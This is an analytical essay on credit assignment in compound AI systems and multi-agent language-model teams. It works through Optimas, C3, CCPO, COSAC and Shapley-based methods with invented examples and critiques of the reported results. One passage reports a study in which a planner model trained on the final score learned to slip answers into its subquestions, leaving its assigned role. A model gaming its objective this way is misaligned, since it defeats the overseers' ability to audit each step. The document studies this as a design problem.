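The problem can arise when a model already contains a restriction on scale. Suppose that plan quality P and editing quality E determine the quality of a solution through a formula with weights that must add up to 1:

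quality = (w√P + (1 − w)√E)²

Suppose the true weight w is 0.5. A plan and an edit each worth 4 on a ten-point scale then produce a solution worth 4. If the developers regrade only the plan on a hundred-point scale, its score becomes 40. The only weight that still gives a solution worth 4 is zero, so planning seems not to matter. With more data, no single weight would fit, and the developers might notice the problem.

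This formula belongs to the constant-elasticity family that economists commonly use to model skill formation. Freyberger shows that common scale restrictions are unnecessary in such models and bias the results. Changing the units of a skill measure from years to months can change the estimated effect of parental investment and the recommended timing of that investment.

Freyberger describes a related problem that Agostinelli and Wiswall had identified. Researchers often fix the scale the same way at every age, which assumes that tests at different ages use the same units. If the formula for skill growth also has a fixed scale, the two restrictions can conflict and lead to wrong estimates. A developer would make the same assumption by treating a point on a plan's grade as equal to a point on a finished solution's grade.

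Some conclusions don't depend on the units. Freyberger shows that the data can identify important effects expressed in terms of a child's position in the distribution of skills. For an AI system, developers could ask how much the success rate rises when they replace a plan of median quality with one better than 90% of plans. The answer is the same whether graders score plans out of ten or out of a hundred.

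## Learning a separate reward for each component by swapping its output

Swapping one plan for another and running the rest of the system from each can also produce training data. *Optimas*, first posted by Shirley Wu, Parth Sarthi and colleagues in July 2025, uses such swaps to learn a separate reward for each component. A swap compares two outputs of the same component on the same input, whereas Arena's random draws compare whole models.

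### From swaps to a reward

In the system with a retriever and a writer, the procedure for the retriever has five steps:

1. Run the system on a question until it reaches the retriever.
2. Sample two sets of documents, for example by changing the retriever's settings.
3. Run the writer several times on each set and average the scores of the resulting reports.
4. Label the set with the higher average as preferred.
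5. Train a reward r to give the preferred set a higher score.

The last step uses the Bradley-Terry loss

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where x is the component's input, y⁺ the preferred output and y⁻ the other one. Wu and colleagues use one language model for all the rewards, with a small separate output layer for each component.

If two complete systems differ in both retriever and writer, votes between them can't show which change caused the preference. Swapping only the retrieved documents keeps the question and the writer the same, so a lasting difference in average scores must come from the documents, provided the developers can restore everything else the writer depends on.

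The number of reruns affects which output gets the preferred label. In the earlier example, the writer turned technical papers into a report worth 3 or 1 with equal probability, and always turned an overview article into a report worth 1.5. With one run from each, the papers get the preferred label half the time, so even with unlimited pairs the learned reward would rate the two equally, although the papers are better on average. With three runs from each, the papers get the label 87.5% of the time. The cost breakdown in *Optimas* for one system counts only two complete runs per pair, enough for about one run from each output.

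### What the reward measures

Wu and colleagues want each reward to have a property they call local-global alignment. If r(x, y⁺) ≥ r(x, y⁻), then

E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻]

where R is the final score and the average is over runs of the later components as they currently are. This average is the continuation value. The paper calls r a local reward, but what the swaps identify is an ordering of outputs by continuation value, which depends on every component that comes later. They don't show whether the documents are reliable or readable in their own right.

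According to Theorem 4.1 of the paper, the reward that minimizes the loss is aligned in this way. The theorem adds that choosing a component's configuration (its prompt, weights or settings) to maximize r also maximizes the final score, with the other components fixed. The proof assumes noisy labels, where the log-odds that an output gets the preferred label are α times its advantage in continuation value V. The best-fitting reward is then

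r(x, y) = α · V(x, y) + c(x)

with an arbitrary constant c(x) for each input. If the better output always gets the preferred label, the labels reveal only the order, as with noiseless judges.

Ranking the outputs by reward is enough to pick the best one for a single question. But one prompt has to work for many questions, so the sizes of the reward differences matter too. One step of the proof is invalid because it infers a higher reward on almost every input from a higher average reward.

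An invented example shows how the step can fail. Suppose a right final answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and the developers run each output once and discard ties. The loss then makes r the log-odds of success, plus a constant for each question. This r orders the outputs correctly but exaggerates differences between success rates near 100%. If easy and hard questions are equally common and the constants are zero, two prompts might compare as follows.

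| | Success on easy questions | Success on hard questions | Average success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 99% | 30% | 64.5% | 1.87 |
| Prompt 2 | 90% | 70% | 80% | 1.52 |

Developers who rank prompts by average reward, as Wu and colleagues do, would choose prompt 1 and get a worse system.

### Keeping the rewards up to date

A reward can also become wrong when a later component changes. In the earlier example, the overview is the better choice for the weaker writer, but a reward trained with the original writer would still score the papers higher. More data from the old system would only reinforce the outdated ranking.

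In *MALT*, Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024) used a similar method without updating the values. Their system has three copies of a language model: one writes an answer, one criticizes it and one refines it. For each question, they sample n answers, n critiques of each answer and n refinements of each critique, which gives n³ final answers. They value an answer or a critique by the average success of the refinements that follow, and use the values to select training examples for each model. Training on these examples improved accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. However, all the values come from the untrained models, so after training, the values of the first answers still reflect how well the old critic and refiner used them.

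Wu and colleagues update their rewards as the system changes. At each iteration, they pick a component at random and improve it using its current reward. To improve a prompt, they try several versions and keep the one with the highest average reward. To improve a model with trainable weights, they use reinforcement learning. For settings such as the number of documents, they sample from the options, favouring those with higher rewards. They keep each change small because the reward may be unreliable for outputs unlike those it was trained on.

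They then run the complete system on 20 validation inputs and keep the change only if the final score rises. After accepting a change, they collect new pairs from the updated system and train the rewards on these and some older pairs.

The older pairs make training more stable, but their labels may be out of date. In the system for Amazon shopping data, each component had 60 initial pairs and gained 10 more at each of five updates. If the first change reversed an ordering and the developers kept every pair, the 60 old pairs would outnumber the 50 new ones even after the fifth update.

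The validation check can catch mistakes like choosing prompt 1, because it uses the final score directly. But with only 20 inputs, it can also let useless changes through. If a change affects four of the 20 answers, and each is equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong, the score will rise 31% of the time.

### When no single change helps

Theorem 4.2 guarantees only a component-wise maximum, meaning a system that no change to a single component can improve. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each component has exactly one best configuration for any configuration of the others. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a different combination of configurations may be better.

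In an invented example, two components can each use format A or format B, and the final score depends on whether they match.

| | Second component uses A | Second component uses B |
|---|---|---|
| First component uses A | 1 | 0 |
| First component uses B | 0 | 2 |

If both components start with format A, each component's output is worth 1 in format A and 0 in format B. These values are correct, and unlimited reruns would confirm them, but they give the developers no reason to change either component. The validation check would also reject changing either one alone, because the score would fall from 1 to 0. The developers would find the score of 2 only by changing both components at once. If the first component starts with A and the second with B, the result depends on which one the developers update first.

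This problem also arises in team theory, which is older than language models and studies people who make separate decisions towards a shared goal. According to *Regularized Stochastic Team Problems* (2020), optimizing one member's decisions at a time usually leads to a suboptimal result when there are several points at which no member can improve alone. Radner's theorem, restated in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), rules out such a result under conditions including a cost function that is jointly convex and differentiable in all members' decisions. A choice between two formats doesn't meet these conditions.

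*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a real example of such a trap. The system had to find one entry in a table of 200 and solve the arithmetic problem in that entry. When GPT-4o mini did both jobs, replacing it in just one of them didn't improve accuracy. But using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find the entry and Gemini 1.5 Pro to solve the problem gave perfect accuracy.

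Their method, LLMSelector, avoided this problem by using another language model to judge each component's own output. The judge marked the entry Claude found as correct, even though GPT-4o mini still got the final answer wrong. The judgment was a correctness label, so it didn't depend on the current solver. Chen and colleagues show that choosing the best model for each job gives the best system if three conditions hold: the final score rises with each component's performance, the ranking of models for each job is the same whatever the other components use, and improving one component never makes another perform worse. The format example violates the ranking condition, because B is better only if the other component also uses B.

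Developers can also search over combinations. *ADOPT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates several candidate prompts for each step, then tests combinations of them, using earlier results to decide what to try next. The format example has only four combinations, but five components with four options each have 1,024.

Zhao and colleagues estimate Shapley values to decide which steps should get more candidates. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over every set of other changes. In the format example, switching one component to B lowers the score by 1 if the other still uses A and raises it by 2 if the other has already switched. The average is 0.5 for each component, which correctly suggests that switching both is worthwhile. But calculating it requires testing both switches together, and splitting the credit equally is a convention.

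### Results on five systems

Wu and colleagues tested their method on five systems with three to five components each. The table shows accuracy for Amazon and PubMedQA, and other measures of correctness on a 100-point scale for the rest.

| System | Task | Unoptimized | Best other optimization method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Predict a shopper's next product | 21.2 | 21.9 (REINFORCE) | 24.2 |
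| PubMedQA | Answer medical research questions | 57.5 | 67.9 (LLMSelector) | 69.1 |
| STaRK-Prime | Search biomedical records | 40.7 | 41.4 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions using several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| BigCodeBench | Write and test code | 36.7 | 35.7 (TextGrad) | 38.9 |

REINFORCE trains model weights directly on the final score. DSPy searches for better prompts, and TextGrad revises prompts using written feedback from a language model. Hierarchical behaviour cloning trains components to imitate outputs that led to high scores, but it was never the best alternative.

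The paper reports an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best baseline. However, it compares the Amazon result with the unoptimized system, although REINFORCE did better, and the BigCodeBench result with TextGrad, although the unoptimized system did better. Using the strongest alternative in every case lowers the average to 10.6%.

Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. The Amazon test had 99 shoppers, so the improvement over the unoptimized system is three more correct predictions. The BigCodeBench test had 70 tasks, and the improvement is less than two tasks. The gains on STaRK-Prime and HotpotQA are larger and provide better evidence that the method works.

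Wu and colleagues gave Optimas, DSPy and TextGrad similar numbers of complete runs, averaging 710 to 800. The calculation for Amazon is questionable because it uses the number of pairs per component without multiplying by the system's three components. Unless the same runs can supply pairs for all three, the true number would be at least twice the 310 runs reported. DSPy and TextGrad were also at a disadvantage on Amazon, where they changed only the last component's prompt.

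### How well the rewards agree with final scores

To test alignment, Wu and colleagues measured how often each reward gave the higher score to the output in a pair that had the higher average final score. The rewards did so for 78.0% of pairs on average, ranging from 65.3% on PubMedQA to 90.6% on BigCodeBench. GPT-4o, used as a judge and given 20 examples, did so for 49.5%, about the same as guessing. This is evidence against relying on an AI judge to forecast continuation values, at least when it has so few examples. When Wu and colleagues optimized a component using rewards of different accuracy, more accurate rewards generally led to better final scores.

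They also varied the number of passages the HotpotQA retriever passes on. The reward was highest at 5 passages and the final score at 10, but the two settings differed little on either measure. Across all seven settings, the reward and the final score rank 17 of the 21 pairs in the same order. One of the four disagreements is between 5 and 10 passages. The other three all involve the setting with 3 passages, which had the lowest final score but the fourth-highest reward.

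A reward that is well aligned with the final score also reproduces that score's quirks. On HotpotQA, the reward favoured short outputs, and the optimized prompt limited output length. Wu and colleagues link this to the F1 score, which measures overlap with a reference answer and so penalizes extra words.

Alignment can even encourage one component to do another's job. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained a system in which a large model was supposed to break a question into smaller ones for a much weaker model to answer. Training on the final score raised accuracy by 31 percentage points, to 55%, but the share of smaller questions that already contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%. Adding a penalty for departing from the assigned role removed 86% of the accuracy gain on average.

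They didn't use Optimas in this experiment, but they list it among the methods that don't solve the problem. A question containing the answer has a higher continuation value when the next model is weak, so a perfectly aligned reward would favour it. If developers want each component to keep to its role, for example so that they can audit the steps, they have to include that requirement in the objective.

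### When people provide the final score

All five systems have automatic scores, so a rerun takes only computing time. If people judge the reports instead, they have to compare a report based on one set of documents with a report based on the other. They still vote on whole reports, but only the documents behind those reports differ.

However, votes don't give each report a number that developers can average. Suppose that one set of documents leads to a report worth 6 40% of the time and a report worth 0 otherwise, while another set always leads to a report worth 2. The continuation values are 2.4 and 2, so the first set is better. But under the Bradley-Terry model, its reports win only 46.4% of the comparisons. Developers who prefer whichever set wins more votes would rank the sets in the wrong order, no matter how many reports and votes they collect.

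They can avoid this by estimating each report's value from the votes and then averaging those values for each set of documents. Comparisons between reports on the same question are enough, because a swap never changes the question. But if the judges want different things, a single Bradley-Terry fit may still give the wrong averages.

Estimating the values of reports also lets the developers reuse the votes after the writer changes. They can run the new writer on the old sets of documents, score its reports with a reward model trained on the votes, and relabel the pairs without collecting new votes. This works only if the reward model is accurate for the new writer's reports.

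Collecting enough votes may still be expensive. Reports based on the technical papers beat reports based on the overview 59.8% of the time, and it takes about 100 votes to distinguish this from an even split by two standard errors. The developers can train a reward on many noisier labels from similar pairs, so they don't need 100 votes for every pair. But if they replace the automatic score in the validation check with one vote on each of the 20 inputs, the check becomes noisier, and a change that makes no difference would win a majority 41% of the time.

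## Teams of language models rerun from a recorded point

*Optimas* uses reruns to train a reward for each component. C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), uses the results of the reruns directly, without a learned reward. It replaces one message in a team of language models, reruns everything after it and compares the final rewards. In papers on such teams, an "agent" is one member of the team, and so one component of the system.

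### How C3 values a message

As a team works, it produces a trace, which is a log of every message, tool call and routing decision. C3 goes back to a point where one agent was about to write a message. It samples several messages that the agent might write there, lets the rest of the team finish the task several times from each one, and averages the final rewards. The goal is to estimate each message's advantage:

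A = E[R | h, a] − E[R | h]

R is the final reward, h is what the agent has read, and a is the message it writes. The first term is the message's continuation value, and the second is the average continuation value of the messages the agent writes in this situation. Both terms are calculated with every agent behaving as it does now, so retraining a later agent can change the advantage.

C3 estimates the second term from the other sampled messages. With n messages and the same number of reruns for each, the credit for message j is

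Â_j = Q̂_j − (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_{k≠j} Q̂_k

where Q̂_j is the average reward of the reruns from message j. Suppose a planner samples four plans for a mathematics problem, and a solver succeeds in 4, 3, 2 and 1 of its four attempts to use them. The first plan's credit is 1 minus the average of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which makes 0.5. The last plan's credit is −0.5. If the first plan also counted towards the average it has to beat, its credit would shrink to 0.375.

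With c reruns of each message, the sampling variance of a credit is

σ² · n / (c(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the reward between reruns of the same message. If all four plans really succeed half the time, σ² is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.29, so a credit of 0.5 could easily be luck. Four times as many reruns would halve the error.

### When a rerun is exact

Chen and colleagues call the credit exact because more reruns bring it as close as the developers like to the true advantage. This requires the trace to contain the whole state of the system. Formally, after any message the developers might insert, everything that follows must have the same probabilities given the trace as it would given the complete state. The condition holds automatically in the teams that Chen and colleagues tested, because each agent reads only the task, earlier messages and fixed instructions. For other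 systems, they distinguish three cases:

- **Recorded:** the trace includes everything that affects the rest of the run, such as tool results and the contents of memory, and the developers restore all of it before the rerun.
- **Resampled:** some part of the system is random, and each rerun draws it again with the right probabilities. The credit is still correct on average but noisier.
- **Hidden state:** something that affects the outcome is neither in the trace nor resampled. The reruns then come with no guarantee.

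Suppose an agent books the last seat on a flight. If the developers rerun the task from an earlier message without cancelling the booking, the flight is full, and every alternative message looks worse than it is. More reruns would only make the developers more confident in the wrong answer. They would need a copy of the booking system that they can reset.

### How well C3 ranks messages

The usual alternative to rerunning the team is a critic, a model that predicts the value of a message from its text. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on a team in which one copy of a small language model plans the solution to a mathematics problem and another writes it. They trained a critic on 400 decision points, with four plans at each and four reruns of each plan. They then checked how well each method ranked the four plans at 100 other decision points, using 16 fresh reruns of each plan as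 a reference.

| Estimate | Average rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Learned critic | 0.29 |
| C3 with 4 reruns per plan | 0.69 |
| A second set of 16 reruns per plan | 0.73 |

The last row is a rough ceiling, because the reference contains sampling noise. C3 came close to that ceiling with a quarter as many reruns. Training the critic on up to four times as much data did not close the gap. But the critic was a small text encoder, so a larger one might do better. A critic also needs no reruns once it is trained.

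Ranking the first agent's messages gets much harder in longer chains. Chen and colleagues measured this by splitting the four reruns of each message in half and checking whether both halves produced the same ranking.

| Team | Rank correlation between halves | Variance of the messages' true values | Sampling variance with 4 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 3 agents | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
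| 5 agents | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| 10 agents | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The noise only doubled between the shortest chain and the longest, but the differences in true value almost disappeared. The first agent in the longest chain only restates the problem, so which version it writes matters little. Under the paper's model of this correlation, each half would need roughly 100 reruns of every message, instead of 2, to match the two-agent result. Reruns identify the credit in both chains, but estimating it in the longer one takes far more reruns.

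Chen and colleagues also used C3 to train the two-agent team. Its main competitor was MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same credit, based on the final result. On the MATH500 test, C3 scored 82.8% and MAGRPO scored 74.5%, a difference of 8.28 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 7.48 to 9.08). On three other tests, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

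The large gain occurred when messages were limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, the untrained team scored 88.5% on MATH500, and training with C3 raised the score only to 89.5%. Some of the large gain may therefore have come from learning to fit the work into short messages.

### Deleting an agent

Another way to assign credit is to delete an agent and see how much worse the team does. This measures the value of having the agent on the team, not the value of a particular message, so it is useful for deciding whether to keep the agent. In an invented example, a planner is equally likely to write plan A, which succeeds 80% of the time, or plan B, which succeeds 60% of the time. The table shows the credit for each plan in percentage points.

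| | Advantage | Deletion credit if the solver alone succeeds 50% of the time | Deletion credit if the solver alone succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | +10 | +30 | −10 |
| Plan B | −10 | +10 | −30 |

All three columns rank plan A above plan B. But deletion adds 20 points to both plans' credits when the solver is weak without a plan, and subtracts 20 points from both when the solver is strong without one. This shift equals the average success rate with the planner (70%) minus the success rate without it.

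Chen and colleagues call this difference the ablation bias, and their Proposition 1 puts a limit on it. Let V be the expected reward given what a later agent reads. The bias satisfies

|bias| ≤ (max V − min V) · TV

where TV is the total variation distance between what the later agent reads with the planner present and what it reads with the planner deleted. TV runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. If the planner never writes an empty plan, a solver that normally reads the plan never sees a prompt without one, so TV is 1. In the example, V ranges over 30 points whichever solver the team uses, so the bias can be at most 30 points, and it is actually 20. More reruns estimate it more precisely but don't reduce it.

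To measure the bias in practice, Chen and colleagues deleted the first agent's message at 150 decision points in a three-agent team. They looked separately at 52 decision points where this message strongly influenced the final answer and the sampled alternatives had different estimated values. The average size of the bias there was 20 percentage points, but the signed average was only +2 because positive and negative values nearly cancelled. Sampling noise probably accounts for some of the 20 percentage points, because each estimate comes from only a few runs.

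*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses deletion to train a team with a Thinker, which reasons about a problem, and a Solver, which answers it. The method, CCPO, credits the Thinker with the team's reward minus the reward when the Solver answers alone. Deleting the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver instead learns from a combination of the team's result and its own result when working alone.

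CCPO can still train the Thinker correctly. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the Solver's reward does not change the average direction of training if that reward doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. In the table, adding 20 points to both plans does not push the planner toward either one. The bias matters more when developers compare credits between agents, for example to decide which agent to replace.

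With one training method, CCPO beat a shared reward on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four base models. But for one model, accuracy on another mathematics test, AMC23, fell from 57.5% to 45%. CCPO also requires extra runs and answer checks, and the experiments didn't give the shared reward equal computation.

### Fitting an additive model to existing runs

C3 and CCPO both have to score additional final outputs. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, avoid this by fitting a model to the runs that the developers already have. They describe credit as under-determined when agents share a single reward, and they resolve this by assuming that each agent's choice adds a separate amount:

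f(a₁, …, a_K) = φ₁(a₁) + … + φ_K(a_K)

Here f is the expected reward, a_k is the option that agent k chooses and φ_k is that option's part value. To estimate the part values, COSAC uses ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with an L2 penalty:

φ̂ = (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹ Ψᵀr

The table Ψ has a row for each run and a column for each option of each agent, with a 1 where the run used that option. The list r contains the rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As with text and pictures, the data determine each agent's part values only up to a constant. The constant doesn't affect credit, which depends only on how an agent's options compare with one another.

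The regression needs options that recur, but free text rarely repeats. In a programming experiment, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore sorted each agent's messages into at most eight groups of similar texts. The regression cannot measure differences in quality between messages in the same group.

COSAC then divides the credit for agent k's choice into a direct effect and a downstream effect:

direct = φ̂_k(a_k) − E[φ̂_k]

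downstream = Σ_{j>k} ( E[φ̂_j | agent k chose a_k] − E[φ̂_j] )

All the averages take the earlier agents' choices as given. Suppose a planner writes a detailed plan half the time and a brief one otherwise. A detailed plan directly adds 0.2 to the reward, and a careful report adds 1. The writer produces a careful report after 80% of detailed plans and 40% of brief ones. Relative to the planner's average, a detailed plan has a direct effect of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and a downstream effect of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so its total credit is 0.3. To estimate the downstream effect, COSAC lets the later agents continue from the plan, but it scores their choices with the fitted model instead of the real reward.

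As with ratings of agents' components, separating the part values requires runs with enough different combinations. If the writer were careful after every detailed plan and never after a brief one, the data could not separate the plan's direct effect from its downstream effect. The data would still identify the sum of the two effects, which is all the developers need to choose a plan for the current writer.

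Deshmukh and colleagues prove that COSAC's credits are unbiased when the fitted model matches the true expected reward for every combination of options. Otherwise, the bias depends on how much the model's error varies with the agent's choice and how strongly that choice affects later agents.

### The XOR game

An additive model can fail to explain any of the variation in reward when the agents' choices interact. Deshmukh and colleagues test this with a game in which each of two agents picks one of four numbers, and the second agent sees the first one's pick. The average reward is 1 if the sum of the numbers is even and −1 if it is odd. If every pair of numbers is equally common, each number earns 0 on average, so an additive model assigns every number the same value, as if neither agent's choice mattered. Yet the second agent can always get an average reward of 1 by matching the first one's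 parity.

Adding a separate term for each of the 16 pairs of numbers lets the model represent this rule. With 64 noisy runs, the extra terms raised the share of variation in reward that the model explained in new runs from 18% to 64%. They also reduced the mean squared error of the second agent's credit from 1.74 to 0.64. But when the true reward was additive, the extra terms raised that error from 0.026 to 0.099, because the model had more values to estimate from the same runs. The number of pair terms also grows quickly, and ten agents with four options each would need 720.

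### COSAC's results

In simulations with known rewards, COSAC's credits were more accurate than C3's when both had few runs. With 16 agents and an additive reward, COSAC's mean squared error was about half of C3's. It was also lower with four agents that interacted strongly (0.92 compared with 1.76), even though COSAC's additive model was wrong in that case. With more reruns, C3's error would shrink to zero, but the bias from COSAC's additive model would remain.

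Deshmukh and colleagues also trained simulated teams, allowing each method the same number of scored runs. They measured regret, how far the reward falls short of the best possible. For ten agents, normalized regret was 0.102 with COSAC, 0.125 with MAGRPO and 0.273 with C3. C3 did badly partly because it used scored runs on reruns, so it could update the agents less often. For two agents, MAGRPO did slightly better than COSAC.

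The evidence from language models is weaker. In one experiment, four small models answered ten multiple-choice science questions and received a higher reward when they agreed on the right answer. COSAC's reward averaged 0.72 during training, compared with 0.66 for MAGRPO and 0.56 for C3. In another experiment, four models planned, wrote, reviewed and finalized short programs. COSAC averaged 0.95 and MAGRPO 0.87, but one task, converting degrees to radians, accounted for 81% of the difference. On the other nine tasks, COSAC scored higher on three, the same on two and lower on four. Both experiments measured performance on the tasks used for training.

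### Measuring outcomes and dividing credit

Reruns, deletions and fitted models all estimate what would happen if an agent acted differently or were absent. Better estimates of these outcomes don't determine how to divide the team's reward among the agents.

Suppose a team of two agents scores 1 if both succeed and 0 otherwise, and the developers know these scores exactly. The scores are consistent with crediting each agent with 0.5, or one with 0.9 and the other with 0.1. The Shapley value, an agent's average contribution over the possible joining orders, gives each agent 0.5, because each adds 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second.

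The equal split comes from Shapley's axioms. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, list four:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Nullity:** anyone who never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** the credit for two results combined is the sum of the credits for each.
- **Symmetry:** players who always add the same amount get the same share.

Together, the four axioms allow only the Shapley value. Without symmetry, other rules are possible. For example, crediting the agents in the order they act satisfies the first three axioms but gives the whole reward to the second agent.

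Developers can often make decisions without choosing how to split credit between agents. If the first agent succeeds 90% of the time and the second independently succeeds 50% of the time, the team succeeds 45% of the time. Raising the first agent's success rate by 10 points adds 5 points to the team's, while the same improvement in the second agent adds 9, so the second is the one to improve first.

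*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) gives Shapley's formula, but its method, SHARP, credits each worker agent with the change in the final result when that worker is masked, as in CCPO. When a team of two workers earns a reward of 1 and both were essential, each gets a credit of 1. If either worker would have been enough alone, both get 0. The Shapley value would be 0.5 for each worker in both cases.

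SHARP's planner gets a scaled average of the workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. This is another convention, and it gives a planner that assigns one helpful worker and one harmful one the same credit as a planner that assigns one helpful worker and one useless one. The complete method averaged 32.6 across four tests of research and question answering, compared with 30.8 for the best alternative. That shows the training signal is useful, but not that it divides credit correctly. After training, only 13% of calls to workers had positive credit. Some of the rest may have been useful but duplicated other workers' efforts.

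Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) carry out both steps in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*. They study a single agent that takes a sequence of actions, and treat each action as a player. They first simulate what would have happened if a baseline policy had chosen some of the actions, then use Shapley's formula to divide the difference between the actual and simulated results among the actions.

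The same recorded actions can get very different credit depending on the baseline. In one example, an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. If the baseline is an agent that acts at random, nearly every step gets similar credit, because a random agent could ruin the attempt at any point. If the baseline is an agent that already knows how to walk to the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit.

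Training an agent to maximize its own share of the credit can make the team worse. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove this for people who can produce the same piece of work in different ways. The same problem might arise with AI components, though this is an extrapolation. For example, a writer could ignore the retriever and produce a report worth 0.1 by itself, or copy an excellent answer from the retrieved documents and produce one worth 1. If the retriever deserves all the credit for the second report, the writer's fair share is 0.1 for the first and 0 for the second, so it learns to write the worse report. C3's credit doesn't have this problem, because it compares the whole team's reward for each choice.

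### When every rerun needs a human vote

In the experiments with C3, a program checks the answers. Deshmukh and colleagues count N × K × L extra evaluations in each round of training, for N original runs, K agents and L reruns per agent and run. If people judged the final outputs instead of a program, then with 32 runs, four agents and four reruns they would have 512 extra outputs to judge per round. At one minute each, 30 rounds would take 256 hours. The developers can't simply reuse old votes, because the agents write different outputs after each update.

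Sharing reruns between agents saves some of this work. In Chen and colleagues' two-agent training, the solver tried each of two plans four times for each problem, and the same eight answers were used to assign credit to both agents. But training made five passes through 7,500 problems, so the program still had to score 300,000 answers. Pairwise votes wouldn't reduce the number of judgments much, since placing eight answers to the same problem on a common scale takes at least seven comparisons.

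Human judgments also add noise. Suppose one plan leads to a good report 80% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, but judges mislabel 20% of good reports as bad and 20% of bad reports as good. The judges would then approve 68% of the first plan's reports and 56% of the second's. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, and the developers need about three times as many reruns to detect it as reliably.

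As with swapped documents, a reward model trained on a limited number of votes could score the reruns instead. More reruns can't correct that model's mistakes, but the developers could look for mistakes by having people judge a sample of the reruns, much as Chen and colleagues checked their critic. For a reference set as large as theirs, with 100 decision points, four messages at each and 16 reruns of each message, people would have to judge 6,400 outputs.
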